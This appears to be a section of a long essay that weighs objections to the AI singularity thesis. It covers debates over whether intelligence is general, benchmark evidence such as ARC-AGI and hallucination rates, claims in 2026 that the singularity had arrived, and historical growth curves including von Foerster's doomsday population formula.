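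Chollet supports this with the no-free-lunch theorem, a name for several results that David Wolpert, partly with William Macready, proved in the 1990s. They show that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average over every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of zeros and ones and has to guess the last. There are eight such strings. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. Any other rule is also right for four of the eight. Chollet concludes that no intelligence is general, and that any intelligence is specialized for some set of problems.

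The theorem's average counts every string equally, but patterns in the real world tend to continue, and a program that expects them to will beat one that does not. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem describes a universe without order, while ours is highly ordered. He added that the theorem applies equally to humans and chimpanzees, yet humans outperform chimpanzees at an enormous range of tasks. Evolution shaped human brains for problems such as making stone tools and getting along with a tribe, and the same brains later put people on the moon. In his view, specializing in "problems that arise in an orderly universe" leaves plenty of room to be better than a human.

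In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had turned the same idea into a definition of general intelligence. They score an agent π by how well it does in every environment μ that a computer could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. The factor 2^(−K) gives simple, orderly environments more weight, so agents no longer all get the same score. Nobody can compute the score exactly, and Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that it also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure K. The critics can fairly say that somebody has to choose which problems count. But once people have chosen, they can compare minds, and a machine could outscore humans under any reasonable choice.

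In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. This measure is relative to a range of tasks, as his earlier argument requires, but a machine can still score higher on it than a person.

His point about surroundings is harder to dismiss, since a brilliant person in the Stone Age could not have discovered relativity. But today's AI systems learn from much of what humanity has written, and developers can run thousands of copies that work together, so the systems can draw on a civilisation and add to it.

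### Pinker against the two Scotts

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made the conceptual objection for longest, and he set it out in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which appears in full in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that is good under professional rules may be bad under college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will therefore build "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence and no singularity.

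Aaronson admitted that he could not define superintelligence and offered the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If it were joined by equally fast copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, and they could all talk to one another, they would soon dominate intellectual life. If that would count as superintelligence, whether anyone can build it becomes an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

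Pinker answered that Einstein "was no Einstein" in many areas. Einstein resisted quantum mechanics and thought that only a world government could save mankind, so a machine that produced such opinions in seconds would not be superintelligent. Pinker also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. This is true of a blind search. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a searcher a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units. But Aaronson replied that the example starts with Einstein's talent for skipping nearly all the wrong theories, and only then speeds him up. Finally, Pinker argued that scientists who think a thousand times faster will not make science a thousand times faster, because data from telescopes and clinical trials arrive at their own pace. This limits what a superintelligence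 could do in a year, but it does not show that the idea is confused, a question Aaronson described a month later as a main crux of their disagreement.

In the same debate, Pinker doubted that larger language models would avoid the blunders that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had found in GPT-3. He wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because the models lacked any model of the world. He also remarked that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or a legal brief, except to show how well it could fake one, though people now use its successors for all three.

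Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had taken the other side in 2022, brought up this record in 2026. By his account, Pinker had doubted since GPT-2, in 2019, that the models would get much more intelligent. One of the blunders in 2022 was GPT-3's failure to reliably count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there, which GPT-4 could do. In 2023, Pinker noted that language models failed to infer that a person alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By 2026, an OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

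These were poor forecasts, though Pinker had hedged the one from 2022. He had also said that its failure would not mean the new models were approaching general intelligence, "whatever that is". That hedge protects the conceptual argument from the evidence. But if no improvement in what the models can do would count against the argument, it gives no reason to expect them to stop improving.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

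On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate after Pinker had made light of the danger from AI in a series of social media posts. Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers debates a spectator sport and a bad way to find the truth, and he gave his reasons in writing instead. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his answer, Pinker objects that those who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through dull and smart humans to a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed.

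Alexander replies that he needs nothing so ambitious. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. He agrees that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a good argument for placing the ceiling at today's level or just below the human one. He cites the joke about supersized machines to argue that words like "bigger" and "smarter" are vague in close cases but perfectly usable in extreme ones.

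Alexander has the stronger argument about omniscience. A machine could know and understand far more than people do without knowing everything, and hardly any serious version of the singularity thesis requires a perfect mind. His extrapolation is less secure. Nobody can say where the ceiling lies, which is a reason not to put it at today's level, but equally a reason not to be confident that present methods will surpass every human ability.

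Pinker's second essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came out on 23 November. It begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote, in which one ending has a superintelligence exterminate humanity. Pinker recalls that he has been sceptical of such stories since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He has since conceded some ground. In 2022 he admitted that GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what a very large network could do, and the 2026 letter appeared under the heading that the dangers of AI are real. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, finds that both men agree the technology is dangerous and needs regulation. But Pinker still holds to his claim about intelligence. Robbins awards him a point for calling it a mechanism and not an elixir, and deducts half a point for taking fifty pages to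 do so.

### Evidence for a general factor

Researchers can measure whether abilities rise together, and in humans they do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Pinker accepts *g* and has defended it. He told Aaronson, however, that it only summarizes many things that make a brain efficient, as horsepower summarizes an engine's performance without explaining how a car moves. The comparison is a good one, but it helps the other side at least as much. Engineers raised the horsepower of engines for a century, and we can use it to compare how powerful engines are even though it isn't a mechanism.

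Alexander cites studies that found similar common factors in rats, in primates and across species, and then turns to machines. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected the scores of several dozen language models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single factor, the combination of scores that best captured the differences among the models, accounted for about 80% of the variance, so a model that was good at one kind of test was usually good at the rest.

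Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, builds on the same regularity. Its Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into one number per model. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and expects a score of

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. Because different benchmarks overlap in the models that have taken them, researchers can place GPT-2 and GPT-6 on one scale even though no single test is informative about both.

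This is strong evidence against the claim that AI ability is a collection of unrelated skills. It has two limits, one of which damages the singularity thesis as people often state it. Adding 10 to every C and every D in the formula changes none of the predicted scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale, where 20 °C is warmer than 10 °C but not twice as warm. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability, or the reverse. If so, nobody can tell from such scores whether progress is speeding up. It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to be "10% more intelligent" than its maker, as Chalmers's is,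 or a hundred times as intelligent as a human.

The 80% is also limited because it describes differences among AIs, not between AIs and people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three generations of a model score 20, 40 and 80 at calculation and 5, 10 and 20 at reading diagrams, while a typical person scores 30 and 50. One factor accounts for all the differences among the models, because both scores double each time. Yet the third model is far ahead of the person at calculation and far behind at reading diagrams. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply to an earlier piece by Alexander, makes a similar point with an imaginary "football quotient". This score would be a useful guide to players' overall ability, but two players with the same score might have quite different skills.

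Models' rankings on some tests also differ from the general ranking. Hector Zenil of King's College London told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that some newer language models did worse than older ones on a test his team had built from the mathematics of randomness. The test measures how well models find the rule behind a short sequence and continue it. Zenil reserves the word superintelligence for a system that does this flawlessly, a much stricter standard than doing it better than people.

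### Uneven abilities and what they imply

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject linear models of intelligence. They expect the pattern in the invented example to be normal, and predict that AI will be "strange", combining superhuman capacities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. Nearly everyone who can prove a hard theorem can also read a clock, but one cannot assume the same of a machine.

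Alexander accepts that AI is uneven but thinks the unevenness will not last. If a machine keeps improving at everything, it will eventually beat humans even at the things it is relatively bad at. In the invented example, two more doublings take the model to 80 at reading diagrams, past the person's 50. The argument holds as long as the machine's weak abilities do not level off below human level.

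*Infinite midwit*, an essay on the blog Experimental History, describes a gap in the models' abilities that is as wide as it was in 2022. It distinguishes objective intelligence, which handles problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, from subjective intelligence, which handles questions such as how to live a good life. Developers can train the first because they can score it. The essay compares believers in superintelligence to players of the board game Settlers of Catan, who can trade a surplus of any one resource for whatever they lack. It argues that no amount of objective intelligence can make up for a lack of the subjective kind. It adds that *g* appears in every test because tests can only measure objective intelligence. The same would be true of the factor that Ruan and colleagues found, since benchmarks need answers that someone can mark. This is a real gap in the evidence,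 but it also makes the essay's claim very hard to test.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers all these critics without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. He says his proportionality thesis need only hold for some capacity, which he calls G, that helps to increase itself. Skill at designing AI is the obvious candidate. It does not matter whether this skill counts as intelligence, or whether a machine that has it is also good at unrelated tasks such as writing poetry.

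Since such a capacity might grow without improving the abilities people care about, Chalmers also requires that large enough increases in G reliably produce at least small increases in those abilities. The single factor is relevant here because language models that are better at programming have so far also been better at most other testable skills. This gives some support to Chalmers's premise but does not prove it. The abilities rose together because developers gave each generation of models more data and computing power and trained it on a wide range of material. If a system improved itself mainly by getting better at AI research, some of its other abilities might lag.

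The reply also deals with the lack of a unit of measurement. If G is skill at AI research, one can compare how long a given improvement takes with and without the new system's help, and time has a zero and a unit. Nobody has to say how many times more intelligent one system is than another. An intelligence explosion would then be a series of equally useful improvements, each taking less time than the last. This could happen even if Kelly and Pinker are right about the word "intelligence". A machine that was superhuman at software, chip design and physics, but very bad at advising people how to live, would be a gadget in Pinker's sense and would still bring about most of what Good described.

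## The view that today's AI methods cannot reach superintelligence

Chalmers's reply requires only that some machine become very good at designing AI. Other critics accept that this may happen one day but deny that large language models will do it. They expect progress with present methods to stop short of human-level AI, so any singularity would require new ideas.

### The claims of arrival in 2026

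In 2026, several leaders of AI companies announced that the singularity had begun, which gave these critics a specific claim to answer. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, dates the first claims. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Sam Altman said much the same on a podcast three days later. In an October lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting, which he published in *Import AI 477* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told economists and bankers that the singularity was here.

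By Good's definition, all but Hassabis were premature, because no machine yet far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* noted in August 2026 that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The executives' own forecasts also place Good's loop in the future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that Altman expected AI to do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. In May, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Clark had estimated a 60% chance that an AI would train a more powerful successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

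Clark quoted Vinge, whose definition suits him better because it allows for superhuman partnerships between people and computers. Clark could therefore admit that people are still involved. His evidence was that AI had supplied core ideas for mathematical proofs, and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. This shows that AI makes experts more productive, but the partnership would have to be far more capable than any expert to meet Vinge's condition. Clark also told his audience what to expect in the coming years, which nobody could do after passing Vinge's horizon.

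Kurzweil's definition is the easiest to satisfy, because a period of very rapid change has no sharp beginning. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Altman's version similarly, as a gradual transformation that starts while people are in control and daily life seems normal. But Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the merger of humans with computers around 2045, so the announcements were early even by his timetable.

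The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Altman and Musk within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, where he goes through several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. His best argument uses Good's definition, which requires superiority at everything, so one clear failure would be enough to rule AI out. Marcus lists ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and counts at most two that AI could do. The list has dated quickly, though, because AI has made large advances since July on two of the tasks: turning mathematicians' proofs into a form that software can check, and mastering the basics of new video games within hours.

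His other arguments are weaker. He dismisses Kurzweil's definition in one line by taking it from a magazine interview about brain implants, but the 2005 definition does not mention implants. He says little about Vinge's idea except that people can still see ahead. He is right that people can still switch the systems off, but Good hoped for a docile machine, so his intelligence explosion could happen even if people kept that ability.

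Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology and organisations, replied on 31 July in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* also quotes their argument that humans and machines are not progressing along a single scale, and that AI is hopeless at some tasks "any child can do". Failures at such tasks are enough to show that Good's machine has not arrived. AI's inability to improve itself matters less, because Good's loop needs only a better successor, which a model could help engineers to train. This inability also does not affect a claim based on Vinge's human–computer partnerships or Kurzweil's period of rapid change.

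The critics are right that the singularity in Good's sense has not happened. Whether today's methods could produce it is a separate question, and the answer depends on technical objections.

### Fixed weights and continual learning

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network. Developers adjust the weights during training and normally leave them fixed afterward, so conversations don't change them. Whatever a user explains to the model goes into its context, the text it can process at one time, and the next conversation starts without it unless other software has saved it. One reason developers leave the weights fixed is that further training on new material tends to damage what a network has already learned, an effect researchers have called catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s.

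People learn continually and get better at a job by doing it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who takes the singularity seriously, compared today's AI to a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He thought AI showed only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because it could not learn continually.

A model with fixed weights can still learn in some ways, however. It can write notes and read them later, much as a laptop can save a file without any change to its processor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compared two ways of running the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. With the weights unchanged, the model's score tripled when the software kept its reasoning from one step to the next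 and condensed long histories. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The objection that a model with fixed weights cannot learn anything new no longer holds, but the objection about continual learning still applies to skills that take months to build. An experienced driver does not consult notes, whereas a model has to reread its notes each time, and they take up space in its context. Companies train new models often, and Shivam reports that the gap between Anthropic's major releases had shrunk to about 60 days. But a new release does not usually contain what the last one learned about a particular customer's business. This is a serious handicap for a machine meant to replace an experienced employee, but less so for one that does AI research, because the lessons of many experiments can go into the next model's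 training.

### False answers and what the theorems prove

Language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Sceptics often say hallucination is built into the technology, and two formal results seem to support them.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), proved that no computable language model can be right about everything. In the basic argument, they number all the models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, and a longer version of the argument makes each wrong infinitely often.

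The "truth" in this proof is a function constructed to make the models wrong, so the theorem does not show how often they will be wrong about anything people want to know. The theorem covers every computer program, not just neural networks, and it also covers the human brain if a computer can simulate one. Because the limit may apply equally to people, it cannot show that machines will never surpass them.

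*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, gives a more practical result about the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model trained only through this stage will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

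Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for admitting ignorance. If tests instead deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − 3(1 − p) on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when p was above 75%. Kalai and his co-authors deny that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

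Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, penalises wrong answers. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50%, although it answered only 20 of the 100 questions incorrectly.

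Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its sister model Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate rose to 59% in November with the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google's progress is the best evidence that developers can reduce guessing if they try. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and the highest net score of any model, 13 on a scale from −100 to 100, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a version of the test from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. The claim that language models have to bluff when they do not know therefore no longer holds.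 Critics can still fairly call the models unreliable, since some of the most capable ones bluff about half the time, and a low rate does not prevent mistakes in long reasoning or in work that nobody checks.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta at the end of 2025 to found his own AI company, thinks language models learn from the wrong material. He wants machines to have a world model, which predicts what will happen next and how the machine's own actions would change it. A machine needs such a model to plan. Infants acquire theirs largely by watching and handling things, and LeCun doubts that anyone could get one from text.

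He has supported this with a rough calculation. A large language model of 2024 was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 million bytes a second, the eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, about fifty times as much as the model's training text. The figures count raw signal, much of which is redundant. People born blind also learn how objects behave, though they have touch, which a language model lacks too.

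In January 2022, LeCun gave a testable example of his objection. He said that no text contained the information that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly predicting that the object would move. Evidently people write down more about the physical world than he thought, or models can infer more from what they write.

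A harder test came in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used a shorthand it had invented to track objects and plan its moves. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what it observed. The program was a world model in LeCun's sense, though only of a game. ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. They therefore involve nothing like the friction, spills and unpredictable people in an ordinary kitchen.

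LeCun was therefore wrong that models trained mainly on language could not learn to predict and plan in an unfamiliar setting. His doubts about physical skill still stand, but they are less directly relevant to the singularity because an AI can do much of the work of designing better AI without handling physical objects.

### Predictions of failure and the results

Marcus published his best-known forecast in a March 2022 essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He suggested that making neural networks larger might already be running into diminishing returns, and recommended combining them with systems that use explicit rules to manipulate symbols. Any such limit was further off than he suggested. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay, GPT-4 followed within another four, and by 2026 their successors were solving famous problems in mathematics.

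His recommendation has held up better. Today's leading systems write and run programs, and use software to check proofs, which Marcus regards as support for the hybrid approach. Astra's private shorthand for the puzzle games fits his view that reasoning needs symbols, though the network came up with the shorthand itself. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers as well as on imitating text, and the models reason at length before they reply. Critics who said that imitating ever more text would not be enough may well have been right, but this does not support those who expected the whole line of research to stall. It is also hard to argue about what "today's methods" can never do when those methods keep changing.

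Long tasks were supposed to be another barrier. LeCun argued in talks from 2023 onwards that a model which writes one word after another is bound to go astray. If each step has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it would get through 100 steps without one 37% of the time, and through 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. The calculation is correct, but it applies only if the model cannot notice and repair a mistake.

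METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Shivam's figures, this length rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, mostly on software tasks. In LeCun's terms, the rate of unrepaired errors fell from about 16% to about 0.1% per minute of human work. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, but errors did not accumulate as the argument required.

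A long-running test of the sceptics' case is the series of puzzles that François Chollet began in 2019. A solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted puzzles that people would find easy and that a machine could not solve by recalling its training data. When he helped to launch a prize for solving them in June 2024, he argued that language models mostly retrieved memorised patterns and that making them larger would not overcome this. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%. Chollet called it a genuine breakthrough and said that, unlike earlier models, it searched through possible lines of reasoning before answering.

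AI systems have since scored above 90% on the first two sets. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. On the harder second set, Opus 5 scored 90.4%. The prize competition, whose entries must run offline, went from a winning score of 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

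ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark scores each level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the AI needed and squaring the result. An AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1%, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%, so the early scores made the models look further behind than they were.

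| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

Some researchers object to the last column because it relies on OpenAI's own software for managing the model's memory. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. But human players remember what they were just thinking, so the last column seems the fairer comparison with people. With OpenAI's software, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI in this way, but acknowledged that Astra had surpassed them.

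One better reason for caution is that developers trained the newest models after the format of the games had become public. On a private set of puzzle games built by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than that predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Live Science also noted that Astra, despite its success at the games, scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's general index in September. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of human-level AI. It is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement and open-ended invention, which its puzzles do not measure.

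## The view that history and economics point to gradual change

Proponents of the singularity thesis argue that change has been speeding up throughout history and will soon break with everything before it. Some sceptics reply that Kurzweil misread his curves, and that economic growth, where such a break should appear, was faster in the mid-twentieth century than it is now.

### Kurzweil's law and his chart of milestones

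Kurzweil's forecasts rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes biological evolution and technology as processes in which each stage produces better methods, which help to create the next stage sooner. Industry also spends more on improving computers as they become better value. Kurzweil concludes that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, a pattern known as double exponential growth.

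Kurzweil does not expect any one technology to improve forever. He predicted that engineers would stop being able to shrink transistors by 2019 at the latest, and that another way of building computers would then take over. By his count, the integrated circuit was already the fifth such method. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years before 1950, every two years by the mid-1960s, and every year by 2001.

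He also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The sum 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) gives about 20,000, but it applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000. A more serious problem is that "progress" has no unit, whereas speed per dollar has one. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, raises the same problem for intelligence.

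Kurzweil charted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer to show that the acceleration is much older than computers. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies time by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) summarizes his position as the view that this trend makes the singularity inevitable, not just likely.

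The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had chosen many of the early events arbitrarily. Evolution offers thousands of candidates, and adding a few more from the age of the dinosaurs would break up the line. Kurzweil defends the chart with a version that uses lists of key events from 15 sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum. These points also fall near a straight line, so he did not create the pattern by picking events that fit it.

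The people who wrote the lists may still share a bias, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Kevin Kelly, who later attacked the idea of superhuman AI, noticed in 2006 that the chart measures time backwards from the present and therefore points to the present whenever someone draws it. Suppose a historian lists four events, from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line and found a singularity in 1500. Real acceleration could also produce this line, but nobody can tell from the chart alone whether it did.

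### Modis and Huebner on a slowdown

Much of the data behind the chart came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who has spent two decades arguing that Kurzweil drew the wrong conclusion from it. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their dispute is almost entirely about whether human progress follows an exponential curve or has reached the middle of an S-curve.

In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) took 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and assumed that all were about equally important. He measured the complexity each one added by dividing this constant importance by the number of years until the next milestone, so a short gap means a large increase. The logistic curve he fitted to the running total was halfway to its ceiling in 1990, which would mean that change is now about as fast as it will ever be.

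The exponential fit predicted five more milestones, in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis saw none. The logistic fit predicts the next milestone in about 2033 and the one after that in 2078.

By his own account, however, the two curves fit the data comparably well except at the most recent point. His case therefore depends on the lack of milestones since the 1990s, and Modis decides what qualifies. He asks for something on the scale of the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. Large language models are an obvious candidate. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 counts, it came 13 years too late for the exponential curve and 11 years too early for the logistic one. *Making AI Inevitable* adds that the belief in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as the belief in exponentials. Kurzweil, whose theory consists of a series of S-curves, says that he and Modis simply disagree about when the curves will level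 off.

Modis also criticises Kurzweil for writing about the "knee" of an exponential curve, the point where it seems to turn sharply upwards. An exponential curve has no real knee, because the position of the apparent knee depends on the scale of the graph. If something doubles every year, its graph has the same shape in every decade once the vertical axis is rescaled.

This is true of plain exponential growth, but in double exponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking and will fall below a year, or a week, on a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that Kurzweil thought an equation of this kind, X′ = kX log X, more plausible than hyperbolic growth because it does not reach infinity in finite time.

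The physicist Jonathan Huebner went further than Modis and argued in 2005 that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He divided about 7,200 important innovations by the world's population at the time and found that the rate per person had peaked in 1873. US patents per head had peaked in 1915.

Dividing the number of inventions by population shows how inventive the average person is, not how fast technology changes. If there are five times as many people and each is half as inventive, inventions still arrive two and a half times as fast. The US patent rate has also more than doubled since its 1915 peak. By 2019 the patent office was granting about 350,000 patents a year, or roughly one for every thousand Americans. About half went to foreign inventors, and a patent is a poor measure of an idea's importance, so the new peak is no better evidence of acceleration than the 1915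 peak was of decline.

### A singularity due on 13 November 2026

A much simpler quantity than progress, the number of people alive, once seemed to be heading for a singularity. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The three authors guessed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population lives better and grows faster. They wrote this as

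dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the number of people, t is the year, and a₀ and k are constants. The data gave a k of about 0.99, which makes growth roughly proportional to the square of the population. When the population doubles, the next doubling takes only half as long. The solution is a hyperbola:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero in mid-November 2026, which makes the predicted population infinite. Von Foerster and his co-authors named Friday the 13th, his birthday, as the date. The formula fit two millennia of population data well, with a typical error of about 7%. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

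| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | infinite on 13 November | 8.3 |

The formula predicted world population well for thirty years. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that the population fell below its predictions only from about 1993. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for 1 July 2026 as 8.30 billion people, with growth of 0.83% a year.

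The fit failed because people began to have fewer children. Cooperation did make them richer, as von Foerster expected, but richer and better-educated parents chose smaller families. The world's birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960. The mathematician and biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, so the fit stopped being correct just as von Foerster presented it. The economist Javier Birchenall, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, attributes the error to treating temporary demographic changes as permanent laws.

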